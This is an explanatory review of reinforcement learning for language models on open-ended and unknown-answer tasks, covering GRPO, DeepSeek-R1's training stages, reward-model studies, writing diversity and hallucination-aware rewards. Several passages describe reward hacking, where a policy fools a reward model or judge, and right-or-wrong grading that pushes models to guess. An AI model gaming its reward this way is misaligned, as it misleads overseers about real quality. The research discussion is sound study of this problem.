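# Reinforcement learning for open-ended tasks that have no reliable verifier: supervised data, short training runs and later substitutes

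## How does reinforcement learning on checkable answers work?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a procedure gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, developers have relied on this method to build reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, but a computer can't check much of what people ask language models to do.

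DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company trained its reasoning model R1, and its appendices contain three requests that differ in how easily an answer can be checked. The first is a competition problem about "b-eautiful" numbers. A number n is b-eautiful if it has two digits in base b and those digits add up to the square root of n (81 qualifies in base 13, where its digits are 6 and 3). The task is to find the smallest base with more than ten such numbers. The answer is a single integer, which a few lines of code can compare with the answer key. The second request is for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". DeepSeek's sample response sends divers after pearls and gold, but countless other poems would do, some of them better, and no key could list them. The third request asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The answer key lists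 Michio Sugeno, so a grader can easily mark down DeepSeek's example response, which names Jürgen Schmidhuber. Without the key, the question still has exactly one right answer, but the grader can't tell which of the two names is correct.

A verifier is a procedure that decides whether an output is correct, for instance by comparing a final answer with a known one or running a program against tests. Answer-graded RL is reinforcement learning whose reward comes from checking the final answer. Research papers usually call it RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced for a simple change to an older method. The older method scores responses with a reward model, a neural network that learns to predict which responses people or another model would prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a fixed function that gives a set reward for a correct response and nothing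 for any other.

Writing the poem is an open-ended task, which has many acceptable outputs of differing quality and no reference answer to judge them against. The award question without its answer key is an unknown-answer question, which has a correct answer that the trainers, the model or both do not know.

### One training step

DeepSeek trains its model, called the policy, with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it introduced earlier in DeepSeekMath. The previous standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate how well a response is likely to do. GRPO drops that network and instead compares each response with others to the same prompt.

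A step goes like this. The policy writes 16 responses to one question, with enough randomness in the sampling that they differ. The verifier reads the final answer in each and gives it a 1 or a 0. GRPO then computes an advantage for every response, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_16)) / std(r_1, …, r_16)

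If 4 of the 16 responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the four correct responses more probable and the twelve wrong ones less probable. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by 15 instead of 16 inside the formula gives advantages of +1.68 and −0.56.

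If only one response had been correct, its advantage would have been +3.87, against −0.26 for each of the others. A single failure among fifteen successes would have an advantage of −3.87, so training would discourage it as strongly as it would encourage the single success. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias of the method, since dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

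Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives the same advantage. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who peer-reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, pointed out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* that training therefore rewards the dead ends in a response if it still arrives at the right number.

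Two mechanisms limit how far the policy moves. The first is in GRPO, which tracks the ratio between a token's new probability and its old one, and stops giving credit for further change once that ratio leaves a narrow band. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, calculates that under the usual setting of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% has a ceiling of 1.2% in that round of updates. The second is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, typically an earlier copy of the policy. In DeepSeek's formula, a response whose probability has doubled incurs a penalty of 0.19 times a coefficient. In a run on a 32-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek kept the penalty very weak by setting that coefficient to 0.001 and replacing the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.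 The *DAPO* team removed the penalty, arguing that a reasoning model has to end up far from where it started. Both teams could let the policy move this freely because they had a verifier they trusted.

When all 16 responses get the same reward, whether they are all right or all wrong, the policy learns nothing from the rewards. Every reward equals the mean, so every numerator in the formula is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and by convention GRPO sets the advantages to zero in this case. *ExTra* (2026) gives a short proof that the reward part of the objective then has no gradient, which leaves only the KL penalty, if the developers use one.

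The chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers depends on the difficulty of the question. If the policy answers correctly with probability p and writes N responses, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N − p^N, according to *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). With 16 responses, 99% of groups are mixed at a success rate of 25%, but only about 15% are at a success rate of 1%. The paper gives a more extreme example, in which the policy succeeds once in 10,000 tries and even groups of 128 produce no update 98.7% of the time.

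As training goes on, the policy gets every response right on more of the easy questions, so fewer groups in each batch carry any signal. *DAPO* samples extra questions and discards those on which the 16 responses are all right or all wrong. When this filter was added as the last of the paper's changes, the model's score on a competition mathematics test went from 42% to 50%.

GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within a group, which matters a lot when there is no verifier. *DAPO* gives a right answer a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1, which produces the same advantages as 1 and 0. Similarly, a reward model that scores sixteen poems between 7.1 and 7.3 out of 10 produces advantages as large, on average, as a verifier does, because dividing by the standard deviation scales any nonzero spread to the same size. If the scores differ for no good reason, the update therefore moves the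 policy at full strength in a meaningless direction, whereas identical rewards would only waste computation.

### The reference case: DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the sibling of R1, is one of the purest large-scale examples of RL on checkable answers. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been trained to predict text, and skipped supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. The reward came from rules. An accuracy reward compared the final answer with the answer key or, for code, compiled the program and ran it against test cases. A format reward checked that the model had put its reasoning between a pair of tags, separate from the answer.

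Each step used 32 questions with 16 responses apiece, or 512 responses, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. That comes to some 5.3 million graded attempts. It took 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips about 198 hours. Over the run, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The first version of the paper, from January 2025, gave the end point as 71.0%, and that figure still circulates.)

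Nobody told the model how to reach the right answer. The reward depended only on the end of the response, so the reasoning before it could shift toward whatever more often accompanied right answers. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent during training, and "wait" was nearly absent early on but rose sharply after step 8,000. DeepSeek's researchers interpret this as reflection emerging from the reward. Kambhampati is more sceptical, and told Science News that training on outcomes alone gives little reason to think the model has learned anything about the process.

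The starting model has to be a decent guesser, because if all of its guesses are wrong, Kambhampati said, "There is no learning signal whatsoever". V3-Base met that requirement. Its training text included a large amount of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's early attempts with 7-billion-parameter and 16-billion-parameter models brought no meaningful gain on AIME. Size is not the only factor, though. The company later trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that specialises in mathematics, for about 10,000 steps, and it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model.

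DeepSeek chose not to use a neural reward model on these problems. *DeepSeek-R1* says that such a model may suffer from reward hacking during large-scale training, and that retraining it to keep up would take extra computation and complicate the pipeline. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving, or while worsening, what the score was designed to measure. Researchers who study it compare the proxy reward, which training maximises, with a reference reward, which is a better but still imperfect estimate of quality. They count it as hacking when the proxy reward keeps rising while the reference reward stalls or falls.

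Rules do not remove this problem entirely. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) claims that ground-truth checks effectively eliminate the risk because a model cannot trick a compiler. That claim is too strong, and the survey itself warns of solutions that pass verification but fail to generalise. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, start from the observation that real verifiers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. DeepSeek's data leave room for the second kind of error, since they include 22,000 science questions with four to eight answer options, on which a blind guess earns the full reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

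Developers also put a fair amount of work into making answers checkable. The *DAPO* team had a language model rewrite the problems in its dataset so that each answer became an integer. For example, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the answer to the new version is a + b + c. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training problems because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. A proof is either right or wrong, so even a subject with definite answers can lack an easy way to check them.

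### Two ways to be without a verifier

The poem has no single right answer, so developers who want to train on poems by reinforcement learning have to assess how good a response is instead of whether it is correct. They can use a reward model or a judge, which is a language model prompted to grade or compare responses. They can also give the judge a rubric to grade against, which is a written list of weighted criteria for that one prompt.

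The award question has a right answer that somebody could in principle look up, but training on it can still fail, and how it fails depends on who lacks the answer. If the trainers know the answer and the model does not, the verifier works, but all sixteen responses are wrong and score zero, so the policy learns nothing. If the model often produces the right name but the trainers do not know it, the group contains correct responses that no procedure can identify. If neither knows, both problems apply.

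A judge is much more reliable when it has the correct answer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that rewards from fixed rules, and from a language model that compares a response with a known correct answer, held up well against reward hacking. According to the paper, the comparison worked best for answers of a phrase or a sentence and carried over poorly to open-ended generation and long-form writing, where correctness is more subjective.

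In the paper's limitations section, DeepSeek's researchers write that reinforcement learning of the R1-Zero kind succeeds only with a reliable reward, which is hard to build for some tasks, such as writing. If a model assigns the reward instead of fixed rules, the policy may find shortcuts that fool the reward model, and the risk grows as training continues. They therefore call scaling up the method on such tasks "an open challenge", and most later work on the subject starts from this limitation. For R1, they worked around it by having people help create supervised data for those tasks, so that the model could imitate good responses, and by running reinforcement learning on them for only a few hundred steps. They hoped that a more robust reward model would be developed later.

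The passage gives writing as its example and does not mention questions whose answers are unknown. But DeepSeek included factual question answering alongside creative writing in both the supervised data and the general prompts for reinforcement learning, so both workarounds also covered factual questions, whether or not DeepSeek saw them as a separate difficulty.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1 went through four stages, and DeepSeek gave names to the intermediate versions.

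| Version | Starting point | Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | V3-Base | Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards | 77.9% |
| Dev1 | V3-Base | SFT on thousands of long worked solutions | 59.0% |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0% |
| Dev3 | V3-Base | SFT on about 800,000 examples of reasoning and other tasks | 78.1% |
| R1 | Dev3 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general prompts | 79.8% |

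As the second column shows, both supervised stages start from V3-Base. Dev3 is therefore trained from the base model rather than from Dev2, and none of the weight changes from the long reinforcement learning run between the two stages carry over to it directly. That run affects Dev3 through the text it produced. DeepSeek had a checkpoint from the run write several responses to each reasoning problem, kept only the correct ones (rejection sampling), and trained the base model to reproduce them. About 600,000 of the examples came from this process, and the remaining 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks without such a verifier.

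The transfer worked, since Dev3 scored 78.1% on AIME 2024, slightly above Dev2, despite being trained only by imitation. Dev1 had dropped well below R1-Zero, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the first supervised set. For the second set, DeepSeek had used the verifier to select which reasoning responses to include. The poems in that set had no such filter, so DeepSeek had to get good examples another way.

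In the last stage, DeepSeek kept the rule-based checks for reasoning prompts and used neural reward models, which it had avoided in R1-Zero, for general prompts. The 66,000 general prompts include creative writing, editing, role-playing and factual questions. One reward model scored helpfulness and the other harmlessness, both trained on ranked responses.

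## What happens to writing when a model is trained only on checkable answers?

R1-Zero's rewards covered only the final answer and the format tags, so two responses with the same integer answer received the same advantage, even if one was clear and the other switched between English and Chinese. Such a reward encourages neither better nor worse writing, so any improvement in the writing is a side effect of learning to solve problems.

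R1-Zero's writing remained weak, which *DeepSeek-R1* attributes to the training's narrow focus on reasoning tasks. The paper also describes the model's output as hard to read and prone to mixing languages. The table compares R1-Zero's scores with those of Dev1 and Dev2, the versions before and after R1's first reinforcement learning stage.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
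| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 |

AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard consist of requests that people might put to a chatbot. A language model compares the tested model's response with one from a fixed competitor, an older version of GPT-4, and picks the better one. The score is roughly the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins, and AlpacaEval corrects its score for judges' tendency to prefer longer responses. In IF-Eval, a program rather than a language model checks whether a response obeyed constraints such as a minimum length.

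A computer can check the constraints in IF-Eval, so DeepSeek could have rewarded R1-Zero for meeting them. It did not, and R1-Zero met every constraint in fewer than half of the prompts. So the weakness extends to checkable skills that the reward leaves out.

R1-Zero's scores can't show whether its training helped or hurt, because DeepSeek's comparison of the stages has no figures for V3-Base. Comparing Dev1 with Dev2 is a cleaner test, since they are the same model before and after a reinforcement learning run on reasoning problems. The run added 15 points on AIME and about as many on a Chinese mathematics olympiad. It added 5.7 points on AlpacaEval and almost nothing on IF-Eval. Arena-Hard fell by 3.8 points, though some of that drop may be noise because the benchmark has only 500 prompts. DeepSeek's researchers conclude that reasoning-focused reinforcement learning has limited influence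 on benchmarks of user preference.

In that run, DeepSeek rewarded correctness but also added a bonus for the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language, to stop the model from mixing languages. This bonus may explain part of the small gain on AlpacaEval. The gap between R1-Zero and Dev1 is much larger. Dev1, which was trained only to imitate a few thousand worked solutions in a conversational style, scored 25 points higher.

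### Separating the prompts from the reward

A model trained on mathematics with a verifier differs from one trained on conversation with a reward model in both its prompts and its reward, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), Yin, Fu and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, varied the prompts and the reward separately. They started most of their runs from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model, and gave each run 5,000 prompts and the same training settings.

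The prompts came from three pools. Math contains competition problems with answer keys. Web contains questions, mostly in science and engineering, that also have reference answers. One example is how much work friction does on a 150-kilogram mass dragged 10 metres. Chat contains open-ended requests without a reference answer, such as a teacher's request for help with a science project.

The verifier for Math was a fixed rule, and the verifier for Web was a small language model that compared the final answer with the reference. Other runs instead used an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which scored the whole response without a reference answer. Each run is named for its prompts and its reward, so Math-RLVR used mathematics problems and the rule, and Chat-RM used chat prompts and the reward model. Training used PPO, with one response per prompt and no KL penalty.

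| Run | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math-RLVR | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web-RLVR | 77.6 | 12.1 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Math-RM | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web-RM | 78.6 | 11.4 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat-RM | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Math-RLVR and Chat-RM scored almost the same on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Math-RLVR scored slightly higher on the harder AIME problems, 14.3% to 11.7% averaged over the 2024, 2025 and 2026 exams. On open-ended requests, it scored far lower than Chat-RM, with 29.9 against 61.2 on AlpacaEval and 64.2 against 79.4 on Arena-Hard.

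Chat-RM did surprisingly well at mathematics, given that only 4.4% of its prompts concern mathematics or statistics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may encode something about correctness. The length of the runs probably matters too. Each run used about 61,000 graded responses, in 60 batches of 1,024, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. A short run can bring out ability that the base model already has, and a run on 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH500 score to 76.4%. The near-tie is therefore weak evidence about what the two rewards would do over thousands of steps.

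Both the prompts and the reward affected performance on open-ended requests. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval with Math prompts, but 12.7 points with Web prompts. Moving from Web to Chat prompts under the reward model added another 13.4. Yin and colleagues attribute this to how much the answers to a prompt can vary. Two correct solutions to a competition problem differ little in ways that a user would care about, so a reward model has little basis for scoring one above the other, whereas two answers to the teacher can differ a great deal.

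The experiment could not include Chat prompts with this kind of verifier, because those prompts have no reference answers. Yin and colleagues' claim that open-ended gains require a reward model therefore rests on the Math and Web prompts alone.

Chat-RM also wrote longer responses, with a median of 729 tokens on AlpacaEval against roughly 440 for the verifier runs, so the judge may have been rewarding length. Yin and colleagues checked this with Arena-Hard's style control, a statistical correction for the effects of length and formatting such as headings and lists. Chat-RM's score fell from 79.4 to 77.0 and Math-RLVR's from 64.2 to 62.8, so most of the gap remained.

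Changing the judge had a bigger effect. Qwen2-72B-Instruct produced the main scores. When Yin and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash rejudge three of the runs, Chat-RM still came first, but its lead over Math-RLVR shrank from 31 points to 13 on AlpacaEval and from 15 to 8 on Arena-Hard. The ranking looks solid, but the size of the gap depends on the judge. Both judges are also language models, and a policy may learn to raise its reward-model score in ways that happen to raise a judge's score too. That would be a form of reward hacking, and only human readers could rule it out.

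### Real gains that level off

Math-RLVR improved substantially on open-ended requests. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 4.3 to 29.9 with no conversational prompts in training. Chat-RM started from the same base model, and Math-RLVR's gain was 45% of Chat-RM's on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. These results give some support to the idea that skill at checkable problems carries over to conversation.

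Much of that improvement, though, probably consists of learning to give a usable answer at all. A base model has only learned to continue text, and a quarter of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses on Arena-Hard ran on until they hit the limit of 4,096 tokens. After Math-RLVR, only 3.2% did. The timing also fits this explanation, since Math-RLVR's AlpacaEval score rose from 3.0 to 27.2 between the first and the fifth pass over the training prompts. Its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from the base model's 58.5% to 7.3% at the first pass, then rose to 81.1% by the fifth. Yin and colleagues attribute the low early scores to the time a run takes to learn the response format.

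A run from a different starting point supports this explanation. Yin and colleagues repeated the recipe on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which its developer had already tuned to follow instructions. Most of the carry-over disappeared. Math-RLVR raised AlpacaEval only from 20.8 to 23.3 and Arena-Hard from 26.0 to 27.2, while Chat-RM reached 35.1 and 45.9. The test is imperfect because this model also gained little in mathematics (from 43.6% to 46.8% on MATH500), so there was less new skill to carry over. Still, the result resembles the step from Dev1 to Dev2, where a much larger model had also learned to converse before reinforcement learning began.

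The gains also level off early. In the ten passes after the jump, Math-RLVR's AlpacaEval score rose only from 27.2 to 29.7 and then 29.9, while Chat-RM's rose from 42.4 to 61.2. More data does not appear to help either. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained on 230,000 Web-type questions with the same small model as verifier, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard, about the same as Math-RLVR with 5,000 prompts.

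Web-RLVR is a partial exception that the paper's summary omits. Its AlpacaEval score was still rising at the end of training, from 27.6 to 31.2 to 35.1, so a longer run might have raised it somewhat further. At that pace, it would have needed much more training to reach even Web-RM's 47.8, and General-Reasoner's score makes it doubtful that the rise would have continued.

The pattern held on Qwen3-8B-Base, a model twice the size, where Math-RLVR scored 35.6 on AlpacaEval and Chat-RM scored 63.6. It also held with two smaller reward models, and Chat-RM scored about 54 with them. Yin and colleagues repeated only one configuration with a second random seed, and the scores differed by about two points or less on all but one benchmark. Their models are all small by current standards, and they trained them without long reasoning, capping each response at 3,072 tokens. R1-Zero could use up to 65,536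 tokens on a response, and nobody has run the same grid of prompts and rewards at anything like that scale.

### Using both rewards

Developers don't have to choose one reward. Yin and colleagues also tested small versions of the mixture that DeepSeek used in R1's last stage.

| Run | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math and Chat prompts, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
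| Math with verifier, Chat with reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Math-RLVR, then Chat-RM | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat-RM, then Math-RLVR | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

In the first two runs, half of the 5,000 prompts came from each pool. Using the verifier for the Math half raised the MATH500 score by 2.4 points, lowered the AlpacaEval score by 7.5, and barely changed the Arena-Hard score. Two rewards in one run also need a common scale, so Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scores of 0 or 1.

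Running the stages in sequence gave the best mathematics scores of any 4-billion-parameter run, but only when the verifier stage came first. In the opposite order, the mathematics stage lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2. This is the study's clearest sign that answer-graded RL can reduce a model's existing conversational quality, though Arena-Hard scores did not fall, and a second stage on Web questions lowered AlpacaEval by less than a point. The sequential runs also had twice as much training as the others, which may explain part of their advantage in mathematics.

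A training run can thus combine a verifier and a reward model without much damage to performance on either checkable or open-ended tasks. But the open-ended gains in these runs still came from the reward model, which has all the weaknesses that led DeepSeek to limit its use of such models.

### What happens to stories

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard mix all kinds of requests, so they measure creative writing only indirectly. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) included a creative-writing benchmark alongside three chat benchmarks. They compared well-known models trained on mathematics with their own models of similar size, which they had trained with a reward model on real user requests. Their models scored 10 to 25 points higher on average. The comparison is loose because several of the mathematics models, including DeepSeek's small distilled versions of R1,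 had learned by imitating a larger model's solutions rather than by reinforcement learning.

Another comparison in the same paper helps explain the failure. Bhaskar and colleagues trained pairs of models with the same reward model. In each pair, one model wrote out its reasoning before responding and the other responded directly. With GRPO, the reasoning model scored higher on creative writing in five of six pairs, by 0.7 to 4.8 points, and lower by 3.3 in the sixth. Long reasoning is therefore compatible with good writing and may help it a little. The mathematics-trained models lacked a reward that depended on the quality of the response.

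A model that writes stories needs to produce varied ones as well as good ones. On reasoning tasks, reinforcement learning narrows the output. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), answer-graded RL typically raises the chance that a single attempt is right but lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts is right. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reports that models also reason with fewer distinct words and a smaller set of recurring patterns after this training.

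This narrowing seems mostly limited to the tasks that are rewarded. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers have released a copy from each training stage. They had the 7-billion-parameter versions write 16 responses to each prompt and measured how much the responses differed in meaning (0 means identical). On story prompts, the base model scored 0.540, and RL-Zero-Math, which was trained directly from the base model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, scored 0.543. A judge preferred the RL-Zero models' stories to the base model's about half the time, so by these measures the training made the stories neither better nor more alike.

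That result should be read with some caution. In the same tests, the RL-Zero models answered between 50% and 61% of grade-school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 56% for the base model. If training changed their mathematics scores so little, it's not surprising that their stories stayed the same.

The Olmo models that went through the full training sequence are more informative. They were trained with SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model, and finally answer-graded RL. Two of these models, Think and Instruct, ended with diversity scores of about 0.20 on story prompts, 63% below the base model, though judges preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Most of the loss happened during SFT, which left Think at 0.240 and Instruct at 0.276. RL lowered the scores by only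 0.006 and 0.023, respectively. For Instruct, RL removed about 4% of the base model's diversity on stories and 37% on grade-school mathematics, where the reward did apply.

Karouzos and colleagues also made Think skip its reasoning. The variety score of its stories rose slightly, from 0.199 to 0.245, with little loss of quality. The researchers suggest that reasoning imposes a kind of template on the story. If so, this is a stylistic habit that a reasoning model carries into fiction.

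*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result for prose style in a larger Olmo model, with 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave the model the first 40% to 90% of a published story and compared its continuation with the author's own. For more than 3,000 stories from *The New Yorker*, they measured how much the style varied from one continuation to the next. The base model's style varied six times as much as the human authors' style. Variation fell to 0.84 times the human level after SFT and 0.49 times after DPO, and was 0.52 times after reinforcement learning. The final model also changed topic in more even steps than the human authors did, and 7.5% of its sentences expressed conflict, compared with about 20% of theirs.

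Li and colleagues write that each training stage narrows the writing, but their own figures for style and for changes of topic barely changed between DPO and reinforcement learning. They did not ask readers whether the stories felt flatter, and they did not examine the training data closely enough to link the changes to particular rewards. The model had also lost most of its variety before reinforcement learning began, so the same training might still narrow the style of a model that started with more variety.

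## What happens on factual questions whose answer is unknown?

Factual questions, such as who won the 2010 Rosenblatt Award, raise different problems depending on whether it is the model or the trainers who don't know the answer. Nobody yet knows the answer to a question about next month's election.

Most research deals with questions the trainers can answer, because a verifier can check the answers right away. But the usual way of grading those answers teaches the model to guess.

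### Why right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing

Suppose the policy has a chance p of naming the right winner. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess scores p on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better however small p is. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response to a test that gives no credit for it, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. They argue that this helps explain why language models keep hallucinating, or confidently stating plausible falsehoods. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

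Birthdays also show how GRPO treats guesses. If the policy picks dates at random, each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and a group of 16 contains a correct one about 4% of the time. The other 96% contain only wrong guesses, so the policy learns nothing from them. When exactly one guess is correct, it gets an advantage of +3.87, and every other response, including any "I don't know", gets −0.26. Over many questions, training can make abstaining less likely but never more likely. A correct guess may teach the model that person's birthday, but it doesn't help the model answer questions about other people's birthdays.

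A penalty for errors changes the arithmetic. If a wrong answer costs c points, a guess earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 1, guessing pays only above 50%. With c = 3, the threshold is 75%, and a guess with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. Kalai and colleagues propose writing the threshold and the penalty into the instructions of each test. (They print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

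Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining. OpenAI's blog post on the same research, *Why language models hallucinate*, shows how much this can affect a comparison of two of the company's models. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Counting only right answers puts o4-mini slightly ahead, but with a penalty of one point per error, it scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

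These errors begin in pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model should get some arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, wrong even if its training text contains no mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays. But base models are often well calibrated, meaning that when they assign an answer a probability of 70%, they are right about 70% of the time. In OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

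### R1's scores on factual questions

DeepSeek tested every version of R1 on SimpleQA and on a Chinese counterpart. The table gives the percentage of questions each version answered correctly.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 66.4 | 58.8 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 |

R1-Zero did as well on SimpleQA as the finished R1, even though its writing was much worse. The largest change was the drop to 17.8% in Dev1. The differences are too big to be noise from the choice of questions. *HalluLens* (2025), a later hallucination benchmark, reports that SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, so the standard error of a 30% score is about 0.7 points.

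The scores do not show how often any version hallucinated. SimpleQA's graders mark responses as correct, incorrect or not attempted, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports only the share correct for the five versions. Dev1 scored 17.8%, lower than R1-Zero, but it may have given more wrong answers or abstained more often, so it could be fairly careful or very unreliable. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. By that measure, a model that attempts everything and gets 30% right is no better than one that gets only 19% right overall but is right on 80% of its attempts.

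The same uncertainty affects the rise from 17.8% to 28.2% between Dev1 and Dev2. The training in between used reasoning problems, which are unlikely to have taught the model hundreds of obscure facts. The model may have become better at recalling what V3-Base had already learned, or more willing to guess. The final stage, which included factual questions scored by a reward model, raised the English score by 5.2 points and lowered the Chinese one by 3.2. As with the writing benchmarks, there is no V3-Base score to compare with R1-Zero's.

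### Rewards that leave room for "I don't know"

Direct evidence about guessing requires counting how often models abstain before and after training. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) did this for four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as word problems with a missing number, and every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and on 8% after ordinary answer-graded RL.

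Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to those. The same model's refusal rate on the word problems rose to 85%. On unanswerable factual questions ("where are all aliens located?"), it rose from 9% to 99%, although the training had contained only mathematics. Accuracy mostly fell by zero to five points, but by up to ten on one small test. The smallest model barely changed until 30% of the training problems were unanswerable.

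A model that had learned to refuse factual questions in general would also have scored 99%, because all the answerable questions in the evaluation came from mathematics and science. The reward also requires every problem to be labeled as answerable or unanswerable. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions, and two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 13% of its changes had failed. On answerable problems, "I don't know" still earned no more than a wrong answer, so the incentive to guess remained.

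A reward with three values removes that incentive. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to c = 1. If fifteen responses in a group are wrong and one is "I don't know", the abstention gets the advantage of +3.87 that a lucky guess got before. An abstention gets a positive advantage whenever its group has more wrong answers than right ones. This matches the 50% threshold, with p estimated from the group's right and wrong answers.

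Wei and colleagues trained models on questions from one benchmark, CRAG, and tested them on CRAG and three others. They did this with and without retrieval, in which a search system gives the model documents that may contain the answer. The table shows the average percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the second row, abstentions and errors both earned −1.

| Training | Right, no documents | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with documents | Wrong | Abstained |
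|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

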